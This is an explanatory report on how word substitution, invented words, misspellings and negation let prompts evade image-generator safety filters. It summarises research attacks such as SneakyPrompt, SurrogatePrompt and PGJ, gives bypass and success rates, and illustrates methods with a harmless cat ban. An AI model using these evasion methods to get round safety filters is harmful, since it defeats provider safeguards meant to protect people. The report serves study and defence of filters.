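# Substituting Words to Evade Image-Generator Safety Filters

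## Image generators, their filters and what substitution means

An image generator is a program that turns a written request, called a prompt, into a picture. The companies that run these programs forbid certain pictures, such as gore, nudity and convincing fakes of real people, and put filters around the generator to enforce the rules. In substitution, a user tries to get past those filters by replacing a sensitive word in the prompt with a harmless word or description that yields a similar picture. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), a report on the safety testing of its image generator, gives the example of asking for "red liquid" to get blood in a picture.

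OpenAI calls such a substitute a visual synonym, which its DALL·E 3 system card defines as "benign words that can be used to generate content" that the company would like to moderate. Its testers found early versions of the model susceptible to visual synonyms. OpenAI treats them as a sign that the user wants the forbidden content, and distinguishes them from innocent prompts that occasionally produced suggestive images nobody had asked for. But someone illustrating a chemistry lesson and someone seeking gore could both write "red liquid", and a filter that has only the text to work on must treat the two prompts alike.

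OpenAI concluded that visual synonyms expose a weakness in text checks, and that providers therefore need several layers of protection. People now make 4 billion pictures a week with the company's tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), so even a very small failure rate would let through many prohibited pictures.

### From prompt to picture

Suppose a provider forbids pictures of cats, and a user types "a cat asleep on a windowsill". *Exposing the Guardrails* (Villa, Mirza and Pöpper, 2025) describes the stages such a prompt passes through in a typical system and identifies where a filter can be placed.

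The prompt filter comes first. It can be any check on the user's text, and only that text, before the image is generated. The crudest version is a blocklist, a list of words or phrases that cause a refusal wherever they appear. Other filters score the text with a trained classifier or use a language model to decide whether to allow it. Any of these should refuse the original prompt. The user then tries "a small whiskered pet asleep on a windowsill", which contains no word on the blocklist.

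In some systems a language model then rewrites the prompt, mainly to get a better picture from a short request. In an example from Google Cloud's documentation for Imagen, one of Google's image generators, the user asks for an oil painting, in the style of Van Gogh, of a raccoon in formal clothes and a top hat. The rewritten prompt adds a tuxedo, a crisp white shirt, a bow tie and thick swirling brushstrokes. Google's API returns the rewritten prompt only when the original has fewer than 30 words, so it does not show users who write longer prompts what the generator received.

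Rewriting can also serve as a safeguard. With DALL·E 3, OpenAI used it to remove the names of public figures and replace branded objects with generic ones. The language model can also refuse a prompt outright. Villa and colleagues point out that its output varies between runs, so the same prompt may fail once and pass later. Rewriting could help or hinder the "whiskered pet" substitution. A language model that adds detail may well write "a tabby cat", restoring the forbidden word, which a filter would catch only if it ran after the rewriter.

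The text encoder turns the final wording into numbers that guide the picture. It does not refuse requests itself, although a provider can attach a filter to the numbers it produces. The image model then draws the picture. It is commonly a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps, using the encoder's numbers every time (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *AEGIS*). Such a model usually has no way to refuse requests either. Developers can make it worse at drawing forbidden subjects, for instance by keeping them out of the training data, as OpenAI tried to do with the most explicit material for DALL·E 3.

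The last filter is the image checker, a classifier that inspects the finished picture before the user sees it. This is the first stage where there is a cat to detect, and the user's wording no longer hides it. Some checkers also take the prompt as input.

Users can sometimes tell which stage stopped them. Google Cloud reports a refusal by the model, a blocked prompt and a blocked picture separately, and it uses different codes for prompts and pictures in categories such as hate and violence. A few categories have a code only for prompts, such as vulgar language, or only for pictures, such as a face where the settings allow no people. According to Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen*, a user who receives fewer pictures than requested can infer that the filters blocked the rest after the generator had made them.

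OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports how much the text check and the picture check overlap in one system. OpenAI ran 3,112 prompts that it had designed to break its rules, and its automated grader found 685 violating pictures among the results. Both checks would have caught 469 of these pictures, the text check alone 60, and the picture check alone 129. Neither would have caught the remaining 27, or 3.9%. The test covered rule-breaking prompts of every sort, so the figures do not isolate substitution, but they show that each check caught pictures the other missed.

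The five stages are a simplification for newer systems. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) covers a model that handles both text and image generation, so there may be no separate encoder and image model. Checks still run before and after generation. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) lists a policy check by a language model before generation and a second model that checks the text, any uploaded picture and the finished picture.

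### Embeddings and cosine similarity

The numbers that a text encoder produces form an embedding, a list that stands for a text or a picture. Training arranges these lists so that things with similar meanings lie close together. Real embeddings commonly run to hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the idea. Let the first number measure how much a phrase has to do with living animals and the second how much it has to do with household goods, and suppose an encoder gives these values:

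| Phrase | Embedding |
|---|---|
| "cat" | (10, 0) |
| "kitten" | (12, 5) |
| "plush toy" | (5, 12) |

Cosine similarity measures how nearly two such lists point in the same direction. To calculate it, you multiply the lists entry by entry, add the results, and divide by the product of the two lengths. "Cat" has length 10, and "kitten" and "plush toy" each have length 13. For "cat" and "kitten", the sum is 10 × 12 + 0 × 5 = 120, so the similarity is 120 divided by 130, or 0.92. For "cat" and "plush toy", the similarity is 50 divided by 130, or 0.38. A filter that blocks anything scoring above 0.8 against "cat" will block "kitten", even if it isn't on a blocklist, and allow "plush toy".

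If no number in the lists is negative, cosine similarity runs from 0, when the lists have nothing in common, to 1, when they point in the same direction. It ignores length, which can mislead. Villa and colleagues used it to compare a prompt's eleven harm scores before and after DALL·E 3 rewrote it. A rewrite that halved every score would still get a 1, and they measured the change in length separately.

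Now suppose the generator draws the plush toy and makes it very lifelike. An image encoder might place that picture at (12, 5), as near to "cat" as "kitten" was. The picture is then close to the forbidden word even though the prompt was far from it. Huang and colleagues use this pattern to identify visual synonyms, whose prompts are "orthogonal in text but converge visually". Orthogonal means a cosine of zero, which is probably too strong, because any encoder trained on ordinary English must give "red liquid" and "blood" some similarity. It is safer to read the word as "far apart", which is enough to get a prompt under a filter's threshold.

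### Synonyms, descriptions and lookalikes

People use "substitution" for several different moves, and a filter that copes with one may fail on another.

A plain synonym is a word with the same or nearly the same meaning, such as "kitten" or "feline" for "cat". It gets past a blocklist that doesn't include it. A filter that compares embeddings has a fair chance of catching it, because the two words are close in meaning in text as well as in pictures.

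Users usually get around a filter on names by replacing the name with a description. For example, "the iron lattice tower in Paris" identifies the Eiffel Tower. OpenAI's testers found that they could get pictures of known public figures from DALL·E 3 by using key words that suggested the person. The company called this "the synonym effect", although the prompt need not contain a synonym. Users can also have innocent reasons for substituting a description. The online essay *or, of assumptions, biases and filters* describes a DALL·E 2 user who tried to generate Moby Dick and got an error, apparently because of the word "Dick", and then asked for a big blue whale instead.

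A lookalike is a different object that looks like the one the filter blocks, such as ketchup in place of blood. OpenAI's earlier use of "visual synonym", which the same essay repeats, covered only lookalikes and so was narrower than the 2023 definition. Year 2049's *DALL·E 2*, a newsletter summary of the risks OpenAI had found in that model, gives the example of a man with ketchup on his shirt, which DALL·E 2 drew although it refused the version with blood. The picture may be harmless, since ketchup on a shirt breaks no rule. Whether it counts as gore depends on how it came out and who is looking. Huang and colleagues warn that a defence that weakens a model's ability to draw blood can also make it worse at drawing ketchup. Refusing acceptable requests or degrading their results in this way is called over-blocking.

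"Red liquid" describes blood and cherry juice equally well. It works partly as a description and partly as a lookalike, so it does not fit neatly into any of these groups.

A substitution reads as ordinary English, which separates it from misspellings and meaningless strings. A misspelling such as "caat" is still the forbidden word with its spelling changed. A meaningless string is a jumble of word fragments, usually found by automated search, that looks like nonsense to a person but that the text encoder places near the forbidden concept. Both look odd, and a filter can treat that as a warning sign. Researchers do not always draw the line between these categories clearly. Huang and colleagues classify SneakyPrompt, an automated attack on image generators, under close synonyms, whereas Villa and colleagues describe the same attack as replacing sensitive parts of a prompt with unrelated content.

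*Asymmetric Bias in Text-to-Image Generation with Adversarial Attacks* (Shahgir, Kong and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "entity swapping" for an experiment in which words added to a prompt make the generator draw something other than what the prompt names, such as a robot instead of a human. The experiment involves no filter, so despite the similar name, entity swapping is different from the substitution covered in this report.

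### Bypass rate and attack success rate

Researchers measure whether a prompt gets past a filter separately from whether it produces a forbidden picture. The bypass rate is the share of test prompts that get past a filter, whatever picture results. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share that get past every check and yield a picture that a person or model classifies as breaking the rules. In *Mind the Gap*, Li, Wang and Wang (2026) write the sequence of checks as a short rule, under which the user gets a picture only if the prompt filter passes the prompt and the image checker then passes the picture.

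Take the provider that forbids cats, and ten invented prompts that all try to get a cat without using the word.

| What happened | Number of prompts |
|---|---|
| The prompt filter refused the prompt | 2 |
| The prompt passed, and the user received a picture of some other animal | 3 |
| The prompt passed, and the user received a picture of a lifelike toy cat | 1 |
| The prompt passed, but the image checker stopped a picture of a cat | 3 |
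| The prompt passed, and the user received a picture of a cat | 1 |

Eight of the ten prompts got past the prompt filter, so the bypass rate is 80%. Only one gave the user an image of a real cat, so the attack success rate is 10%. If a judge also counts the toy as a cat, the success rate doubles to 20%, even though the system and the prompts haven't changed.

In OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT Images 2.5, far more prompts produced a visible picture than a violating one. The prompts were designed to break OpenAI's rules. With one version of the model, 77.0% of them led to a safe picture, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% would have shown the user a violating picture. The safeguards blocked 89.1% of the sexual prompts but only 9.2% of the political ones, so anyone who counted every visible picture as a bypass would conclude that political prompts got through about eight times as often. Yet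 violating pictures came to 0.52% of the sexual prompts and 0.35% of the political ones, because the model had answered nearly all the political prompts with something harmless. OpenAI notes that its automatic labels may contain errors, and a difference that small could easily be noise.

Li and colleagues found the same split when they compared attacks on GPT-image-2, a commercial OpenAI model. Every prompt from an older attack, MMA-Diffusion, got past the service's moderation. With one picture per prompt, one automated judge flagged no pictures as unsafe and another gave a success rate of 13.33%. When Li and colleagues generated four pictures per prompt and counted a success if any was unsafe, the two rates rose to 13.33% and 33.33%.

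## 2022: word lists and why they miss substitutes

A blocklist is the simplest prompt filter to build and the easiest to evade by substituting words. It checks whether the spelling of words in a prompt matches a list, without considering what the words mean.

### How a blocklist matches a prompt

Suppose the provider that forbids pictures of cats has a blocklist with one entry, "cat". The program lowercases the prompt, splits it at spaces and punctuation, and compares each piece with the entry. It refuses "a cat asleep on a windowsill" but accepts "two cats asleep on a windowsill", because "cats" is a different string.

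The provider can catch the plural by searching for the letters "cat" anywhere in the prompt, but then it also refuses prompts containing "cathedral", "caterpillar" or "education". A better method is to reduce each word to its stem, the part that stays the same when the ending changes. "Cats" then matches "cat", but "cathedral" does not. Stemming doesn't catch "kitten", which needs its own entry.

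Some entries have to be phrases. To block Russian Blue, a breed of cat, a provider can hardly ban "Russian" or "blue", so it lists the two words together. Even a phrase sometimes blocks a harmless prompt, as when a program that ignores punctuation refuses "a Russian blue-and-white teapot". Phrases can also serve as exceptions, so that "cat burglar" is allowed even though "cat" is banned. Adobe's *Reducing biased and harmful outcomes in generative AI* mentions a "bypass list" of allowances in Firefly, the company's image generator.

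### Why providers started with lists

Checking a prompt against a word list takes a tiny fraction of a second and needs no trained model. The check runs before the generator starts, so refusing a prompt uses almost no computing power. New entries also take effect at once. When fake pictures of Donald Trump's arrest spread in March 2023, the image service Midjourney added "arrest" to its forbidden words, according to The Decoder's *Midjourney ends free image creation, but finally comes to the web*.

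The alternatives were slow and expensive. In The Intercept's *AI Art Sites Censor Prompts About Abortion* (2023), Bill Howe, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, said a company could go through its whole training set and remove or balance the sexualised pictures, or make a similar correction partway through training. Howe said companies instead "lock down the prompts", which was the cheapest and quickest option.

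A rule about words is also easy to explain. When the same reporter asked Midjourney for a picture of abortion pills in the style of Matisse, it replied that the word "abortion" was banned. DALL·E 2 replied only that the request might not follow its content policy. In *Computer says no*, Rakova describes getting that message for a prompt about DALL·E 2's feelings on environmental degradation, and being unable to tell whether the problem was politics, deception or the word "degradation". The message doesn't show whether a word list was responsible. However, naming the banned word, as Midjourney did, also shows users which word to replace.

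Neither company said much about what was on its list. OpenAI said that DALL·E 2 would not generate an image if its filters found that a prompt might break the rules, and listed violent, adult and political content among the forbidden categories. In 2022 it announced that it had made the filters more accurate "while still allowing creative expression", and that it rejected attempts to create the likeness of public figures. The firmest evidence that DALL·E 2 had a blocklist came later, from the DALL·E 3 system card, which describes lists "informed by our previous work on DALL·E 2", and from Villa and colleagues, who concluded from DALL·E 2's behaviour that it used one.

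An early version of Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* set a PG-13 standard and said the company would "block some text inputs automatically". Users found out which inputs by trying them. Julia Rockwell, a clinical data analyst, wanted a picture of a placenta for a friend who studies the organ, and Midjourney refused. She then found that it blocked many terms for reproductive anatomy but allowed "liver" and "kidney". The Intercept found that Midjourney would draw a stethoscope but not a speculum. Stanley-Becker and Harwell reported in *Trump, the Pope and Yoda* that Midjourney allowed pictures of other world leaders but not of Xi Jinping. Boucher, a user who had worked in content moderation, got a "banned prompt" warning after typing only "xi". A filter that matched those letters wherever they stood alone would also block a request for a portrait of Louis XI.

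### Why no list covers every description of a cat

A provider could list every name for a cat, including synonyms, breeds, words like "kitten" and "tom", and the equivalents in fifty languages. That list would be long but finite, whereas no list could cover every way to describe a cat without naming it.

Suppose someone lists 20 facts about cats, such as that they have whiskers, purr and chase mice, and words each fact in five ways. There are 1,140 ways to choose three of the facts and 125 ways to word each choice, which gives 142,500 descriptions. Counting different orders of the three facts brings the total to 855,000. All of these come from only 100 short phrases, and the total excludes descriptions that rely on shared knowledge, such as "the grinning animal that Alice meets in a tree".

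The provider might try to list the 100 phrases instead of their combinations, but each phrase fits many other things, and only the combination identifies a cat. A ban on "whiskers" would block the earlier example, "small whiskered pet", if the program reduces "whiskers" and "whiskered" to the same stem. It would also block prompts that mention the whiskers of walruses, otters or mice, just as a ban on "purr" would block a purring engine. The provider could block a prompt only when two or three of these words appear together. That would allow the engine but still block the otter, and it would miss any description of a cat that used only one of the words.

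Word lists can also misjudge prompts that contain a forbidden word, because the word's meaning depends on context. For example, "cat" appears in requests for a CAT scan, the Cat's Eye Nebula and a portrait of the singer Cat Stevens, none of which is a request for an animal. A DALL·E 2 user apparently could not get an image of Moby Dick because of the word "Dick". After Midjourney banned "arrest", a teacher who wanted to illustrate the arrest of Rosa Parks would have had the same problem.

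Because word lists ignore negation, they can block acceptable prompts and miss prompts that break the rules. A list that contains "cat" blocks "an empty windowsill, no cats anywhere", even though the user has asked for a picture without cats, as the provider wants. niji・journey, a sister service of Midjourney, has a field where users can name things to leave out of the picture. Its help page, *My prompt is constantly getting rejected, what am I doing wrong?*, lists putting clothes in that field as a common reason for refusal by its AI moderator. No sensible blocklist would contain "clothes", because the word is only a problem when the user asks to leave clothes out.

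### The arithmetic of over-blocking

Even a word list that rarely makes a mistake can be wrong in most of its refusals. Suppose 1,000 of 1,000,000 prompts break the rules, and the list blocks 600 of those along with 1% of the other 999,000. It would then wrongly block 9,990 prompts, about 94% of all its refusals.

| | Break the rules | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 600 | 9,990 | 10,590 |
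| Allowed | 400 | 989,010 | 989,410 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 600 of the 10,590 refusals are correct, or about 6%. Rule-breaking prompts are so rare that wrongly blocking 1% of acceptable prompts produces far more refusals than catching 60% of the rule-breaking ones. For half the refusals to be correct, the list could wrongly block no more than 600 acceptable prompts, an error rate of 0.06%. If rule-breaking prompts made up a tenth of the traffic instead of a thousandth, 87% of the original list's refusals would be correct.

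Suppose the provider now adds "whiskers" and similar words, and the longer list catches 700 rule-breaking prompts but wrongly blocks 2% of the rest. It stops 100 more bad prompts than the shorter list, but also 9,990 more good ones, or about 100 good prompts for each extra bad one. Howe complained that real lists produce "tons of false positives and tons of false negatives", and adding entries reduces the false negatives only by increasing the false positives.

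A real figure from the period supports this, although it concerns pictures rather than a word list. Jang (2022), in *DALL·E 2 research preview update*, reported that OpenAI had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the pictures that early users downloaded or shared publicly. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flags as violations. They did not confirm the other seven in ten, in a group of trusted users who very seldom broke the rules. OpenAI closed accounts only after a person had confirmed the violation. Midjourney's list was harsher on some innocent users. PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans Words About the Reproductive System to Fight AI Porn* (2023) reported that typing one of the banned anatomical words could get a user temporarily blocked.

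### Pictures from words that no list contains

By the summer of 2022 there was evidence that image generators could respond to made-up words, which a word list would not contain. Giannis Daras and Alexandros Dimakis noticed that DALL·E 2 sometimes drew gibberish text in its pictures, and that using one piece of this text as a prompt produced pictures of birds. They suggested that the model had a hidden vocabulary. *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words* (Millière, 2022) offered a simpler explanation. The text encoder breaks unfamiliar words into fragments, and the gibberish began with the same fragments as the Latin names of two bird families.

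Most of the gibberish had no reliable meaning, so it was not much use for getting around a filter. Looking for something more dependable, Millière tried two methods. The first takes the words for one thing in several European languages and joins pieces of them into a new word that means nothing to most readers. With DALL·E 2, this gave consistent pictures of birds, butterflies, rabbits, cliffs and firefighters, even when the pieces did not match the fragments the encoder splits words into. The second method imitates the look of a class of names. An invented word that resembled a German place name produced a German-looking village, and mock-Latin species names produced animals and other organisms. This method gives much less control over the picture, and Millière considered it less of a threat.

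Some of the invented words also worked on DALL·E mini, which has a different design, training data and way of splitting words. Others did not, including one that produced images of butterflies in DALL·E 2 but mushrooms in DALL·E mini. Millière suspected that larger models might be more vulnerable because they learn stronger links between word fragments and pictures, but two models are too few to settle that.

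Millière concluded that the results show the "insufficiency of keyword-based blacklists". The experiments support this, because the generator drew a butterfly from an invented word that a list forbidding "butterfly" could not match. However, they used harmless subjects, and the paper presents sample pictures without a success rate or a test of forbidden content against a working filter.

Millière considered refusing any prompt that contains a word missing from a large multilingual dictionary. This would stop invented words, but it would also block many prompts with proper names or typing errors. It would not stop "a small whiskered pet", because all of those words are in the dictionary. He also proposed turning the finished picture back into related words and applying the blocklist to those, which would work better against both invented words and descriptions made of ordinary words.

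Ordinary users could get past filters with simpler methods. The Intercept reported that Rockwell got past Midjourney's filter by changing the spelling of a medical phrase it had blocked. The phrase was innocent, but some of the resulting images showed nudity and injuries unrelated to medicine. The word list had been hiding this fault in the model, and anyone who bypassed the list could encounter it, whatever their reason.

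### Midjourney's move from banned words to context

In February 2023 Midjourney's founder, David Holz, called the bans on anatomical words a stopgap while the company improved its AI, as PetaPixel reported. The fake Trump pictures the next month made the problem more urgent. Users could easily get around the ban on "arrest" by rewording their prompts, and The Decoder pointed out that Midjourney could not keep adding words without making its product less useful. In April Holz said he was testing a system that would be "much smarter" and would not rely on banned words.

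The new system arrived alongside version 5.1 of the Midjourney model that spring. According to The Decoder's *Midjourney now has an easy mode and a new AI moderation system*, an AI moderator first scanned the prompt quickly, reading the words in context. If it raised an alert, the user could object, and a more powerful AI system would review the prompt. The second review was "quite expensive", so Midjourney limited users to 25 unsuccessful objections a day. The company hoped that innocent prompts would have "an almost 100% chance" of getting through.

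The design makes sense given the arithmetic above. If the quick scan refused 10,590 prompts in a million, the better but more expensive system would have to read about 1% of the traffic at most. But this second step can only correct wrong refusals. Nobody objects when a prompt gets through, so a substitution that gets past the quick scan never reaches the second system.

Both kinds of mistake continued after the change. In August 2023 the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Midjourney is being used to generate conspiratorial and racist images* reported that users were still making such pictures, often with prompts that described the offensive scene openly. Midjourney was failing to enforce its rules on plain requests, with no substitution involved. Before the 2024 American election, Midjourney started to block pictures of Joe Biden and Donald Trump. PBS's *AI image generator Midjourney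 blocks images of Biden and Trump* (2024), an Associated Press story, describes a "Banned Prompt Detected" message for the candidates' names. GZERO Media's *Midjourney quiets down politics* reports that the AI moderator refused a request for the two men shaking hands as "probably against our community standards". Even a moderator that can read context will refuse a harmless request if the company's policy is to avoid the subject.

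The current version of Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* says that the company automatically blocks some text and image inputs, and that inputs that aren't blocked are not necessarily allowed. Users remain responsible for their requests whether or not a filter stops them.

### What lists are still good for

A blocklist is still useful. In the invented example, it stopped 600 of the 1,000 rule-breaking prompts at almost no cost. Many people who name a forbidden thing are careless, curious or unaware of the rule, and a refusal may be enough to stop them. A list can also keep the generator from drawing something unpleasant when a user includes a listed word innocently.

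Lists work best on words with few innocent uses, such as racial slurs. Adobe calls them "extremely successful" at suppressing hateful and derogatory language, although it gives no figures. The company advises against banning every word that could be considered violent, such as "zombie" or "plague", and recommends starting with strict lists and easing them as the trained classifiers improve. Instead of refusing a prompt, Firefly can also delete a listed word and draw the rest, so that a request for a named celebrity dancing produces a woman dancing.

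Names are well suited to blocklists for similar reasons. In an early trial of DALL·E 3, OpenAI found public figures in about 3,500 pictures from more than 100,000 requests, and responded in part by adding names to its blocklist. The model had sometimes drawn public figures the user had not named, which no list of names could prevent, so OpenAI also added a classifier to detect public figures in the finished pictures.

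By then the blocklist was one layer among several. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) still describes blocklists for the company's video generator, alongside trained classifiers and a customised language model that reads the prompt together with any uploaded pictures. OpenAI adjusted the lists after outside testers tried to get past them. Its April 2026 system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 does not mention a blocklist.

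## 2023: why a filter and a generator read the same prompt differently

Ba, Cheng and colleagues (2023) used ordinary words to get past Midjourney's AI moderator when it was only a few months old. Their paper, *SurrogatePrompt*, traced the weakness to a difference in how the filter and the generator learn. The filter learns from examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe, while the generator learns from an enormous collection of captioned pictures without those labels. The filter can therefore pass a prompt from which the generator produces an unsafe image.

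Suppose the provider that forbids cats trains a filter on 10,000 prompts, each of which its staff have marked as a request for a cat or not. Most of the cat prompts will contain "cat", "kitten" or the name of a breed, because that is how people usually ask for one. The filter learns those words well but little about whiskers. The generator has trained on millions of photographs of cats, and many of their captions won't mention a cat because anyone looking at the picture can see it. One might read "Our little troublemaker, asleep in the sun again". From enough captions like that, the generator learns a link between sunny windowsills and cats that no labeller wrote down.

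Ba and colleagues emphasize human criteria, but the coverage of the labelled examples probably matters at least as much. A person who read "the grinning animal that Alice meets in a tree" would readily label it a cat. The filter misses it because none of the 10,000 prompts was similar.

A few months earlier, *SneakyPrompt* (Yang, Hui and colleagues, 2023) had described a filter as a boundary that divides the space of text embeddings into a refused side and an allowed side. In this description, prompts with similar forbidden meanings form a ball, and if the boundary cuts through the ball, the filter allows some of those prompts.

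In the two-number embeddings from earlier, a filter that blocks anything scoring above 0.8 against "cat" refuses every phrase within about 37 degrees of it. If the generator draws a cat for every phrase within 50 degrees, the phrases between 37 and 50 degrees pass the filter and produce cats. The provider could lower the threshold to 0.64, which corresponds to 50 degrees. But in a real system, not every phrase within that angle produces a cat, so the wider filter would also refuse some requests for foxes and rabbits.

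Neither team could test its explanation against the commercial filters it got past, because they were closed to outsiders. Ba and colleagues called their explanation a hypothesis, based on other research and their own experience with the generators. A filter that was simply too lenient would also have let the same prompts through.

### The first automated attacks

SneakyPrompt automatically replaced the sensitive words in a refused prompt. It got past DALL·E 2's filter 57% of the time, with an average of about 25 queries per prompt, and a prompt that had passed once continued to pass. Yang and colleagues posted the work in May 2023 and presented it at a leading security conference the next year. To illustrate the method harmlessly, they added a filter against cats and dogs to DALL·E 2. In one example, "glucose" replaced "cat" in a sentence about petting something adorable and little, and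 DALL·E 2 drew a cat. The mention of petting may have contributed more to that result than "glucose" did. A person would also find the sentence odd, unlike one that used "a small whiskered pet".

SurrogatePrompt, a method from Ba and colleagues, replaced the sensitive part of a prompt with harmless wording, some of it written by a language model. It passed Midjourney's filter 88% of the time in the category combining politicians with weapons, and 54.3% of the time in the one combining politicians with blood. These are averages, and in the blood category one way of producing the wording passed every time while another passed only 7.5% of the time. The published breakdown for weapons gives 160 passes in 184 prompts, which is 87% rather than the reported 88%.

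All of these are bypass rates. Yang and colleagues measured how closely whole collections of pictures resembled each other, which doesn't show how many individual pictures broke the rules. Ba and colleagues judged individual pictures. An automatic classifier rated 52.9% of those in the weapons category unsafe, and 81% in a larger run on the same category. Two of the authors checked a sample by eye, counting a picture only if it was harmful and the politician was recognisable, and each accepted about half.

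Yang and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI and to Stability AI, the company behind the downloadable generator Stable Diffusion. OpenAI did not reply, while Stability AI wanted to work with them on better filters. Ba and colleagues informed Midjourney on 31 August 2023 and Stability AI on 25 March 2024. Both companies acknowledged the findings and agreed to their publication.

### A formal definition

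In 2026 Li and colleagues gave the mismatch a name, the Filter-Generator Discrepancy, and a definition. Take a prompt x, a reworded prompt x′ and a visual concept c, such as a cat. Let A stand for how recognisable the concept is in a prompt, with F for the filter and G for the generator. An ideal rewording meets two conditions:

A_F(x′, c) ≪ A_F(x, c)

A_G(x′, c) ≈ A_G(x, c)

A successful substitution makes the concept much less recognisable to the filter but leaves it about as recognisable to the generator. Invented scores show why both conditions matter.

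| Prompt | Filter's score for "cat" | Generator's score for "cat" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a cat asleep on a windowsill" | 0.95 | 0.95 | Refused |
| "a small whiskered pet asleep on a windowsill" | 0.30 | 0.85 | Passes, and the picture shows a cat |
| "something asleep on a windowsill" | 0.10 | 0.20 | Passes, and the picture could show anything |

The vague third prompt gets past the filter more easily than the second, but it fails as a substitution because neither the filter nor the generator connects it to a cat. A bypass rate counts both prompts as successes.

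The definition improves on the 2023 explanation because it makes a claim about each half of the system, and researchers can look for evidence on each separately. But nobody can measure A directly in a filter or a generator. Li and colleagues estimated it with other, publicly available models, and their estimate for the generator compares texts rather than pictures. They also point to two specific places where the filter and the generator differ.

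### Splitting text into pieces

Models split text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary before processing it. Many small filters build on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. If a BERT filter can't assemble a word from its vocabulary, it replaces the whole word with an "unknown" marker and loses the spelling. Many generators use CLIP, a text encoder that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. CLIP can break any word into the bytes that store it, so it never uses the marker.

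Suppose a user writes "cat" with a character that BERT's vocabulary lacks. The filter receives "an unknown asleep on a windowsill", which contains nothing to block. CLIP receives a few fragments of the word, some of which it still associates with cats. Millière's invented words worked similarly in 2022, when DALL·E 2 drew birds from fragments of bird names.

This explains odd spellings and made-up words better than it explains substitution. "Small", "whiskered" and "pet" are ordinary English words that BERT can represent. A provider could also close this gap fairly easily by choosing a filter that splits text the same way the generator does.

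### Word order and negation

The other difference affects prompts made entirely of ordinary words. A filter built on a large language model takes account of grammar, whereas CLIP responds mainly to which words are present and much less to how they fit together. This may be because CLIP was trained to match photographs with captions, which usually requires only identifying the things they share, such as a cat, a dog and a sofa. Captions also seldom mention what a picture leaves out.

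Suppose a rule forbids only pictures of cats chasing dogs. A filter that parses grammar allows "a dog chasing a cat", but a generator that mostly ignores word order may draw the cat chasing the dog. Negation causes the same problem. A language model will correctly interpret "an empty windowsill, no cats anywhere" as a request for a picture without cats, but the generator may draw one because the prompt contains "cats". A blocklist would refuse this prompt because it ignores the "no", and refusing is safer if the generator does too. Villa and colleagues found this kind of gap in DALL·E 3 between the language model's understanding of a prompt and the CLIP embedding.

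Two recent benchmarks show that generators still have this problem with harmless prompts. For one of them, *NegT2IBench*, Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026) gave 4,800 prompts to eleven versions of downloadable generators and scored 211,200 pictures. Nine of the eleven did worse on prompts with one negated statement than on prompts with one positive statement. The drop was largest for colour, from 85.0% correct pictures for prompts such as "a red cup" to 31.3% for prompts such as "a non-red cup". For 41.5% of the failed statements across the whole test, the picture showed exactly what the prompt had ruled out.

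Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, also tested commercial systems. They made pairs of prompts, one asking for something and the other ruling it out, as in "a desk without a lamp". They scored each picture for the thing's presence and subtracted the second score from the first. A perfect generator would get 1, and one that ignored negation would get 0. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 got 0.093, compared with an average of 0.027 for three downloadable models on the same prompts. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image also did better than the downloadable models, but Midjourney v7 did not.

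Those scores are probably too low, because the automatic scorers were poor at detecting when something was absent. The ranking is more reliable than the scores themselves. People who looked at pictures from two of the downloadable models still found the thing the prompt had negated in 87% of them, so the failure is real.

CLIP doesn't explain all of this. In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) examined three versions of CLIP's text encoder. Using the numbers from its fourth layer, they could tell captions from their negated versions with at least 99% accuracy. The information was weaker in the late layers, and generators usually use the output from the end of the encoder. But a better encoder may not be enough. When Elfatairy and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a version of CLIP trained to handle negation, its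 overall accuracy rose only from 14.5% to 14.9%. The two runs also differed in another setting, so this isn't a clean test, but it suggests that a generator also has to learn how to use the negation it receives from the encoder.

None of these benchmarks included a safety filter. They support the generator's half of the definition, at least for negation. They also show that the mismatch can occur without an attacker, such as when someone asks for a room without a lamp.

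### The 2026 test of six systems

Li and colleagues tested filters and generators together. They started with 150 prompts describing forbidden pictures, 120 of them sexual and the rest on subjects such as violence and politics. They reworded each prompt using six attack methods, including their own, and ran the reworded prompts through six systems, each pairing one of two filters with one of three versions of Stable Diffusion. One filter was a small BERT-type classifier and the other was ShieldGemma, a language model from Google. Two automatic judges rated the pictures.

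PGJ, one of the older methods, replaces sensitive expressions with descriptions of things that look similar, which is close to what OpenAI means by visual synonyms. Of its 150 prompts, 91 (60.7%) passed the classifier, but only 33 (22.0%) led Stable Diffusion 1.5 to produce a violating picture. The table gives bypass rates and attack success rates for PGJ and two other methods, with one picture per prompt.

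| Method | Filter | Passed the filter | Violating picture, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Violating picture, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Violating picture, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGJ | Classifier | 60.7% | 22.0% | 20.7% | 16.7% |
| PGJ | Language model | 37.3% | 14.7% | 12.7% | 10.7% |
| Li and colleagues | Classifier | 75.3% | 42.7% | 25.3% | 18.7% |
| Li and colleagues | Language model | 49.3% | 26.0% | 15.3% | 13.3% |
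| MMA-Diffusion | Language model | 32.0% | 30.0% | 7.3% | 12.7% |

Within each row, the prompts and the filter are the same, and only the generator changes. The clearest example is MMA-Diffusion, which tunes its prompts using the internal workings of Stable Diffusion 1.5. With that generator, nearly every prompt that passed the filter produced a violating picture, but with Stable Diffusion 3.5, fewer than a quarter did. A prompt that exploits the mismatch between a filter and one generator can therefore be much less effective when the same filter is paired with another generator.

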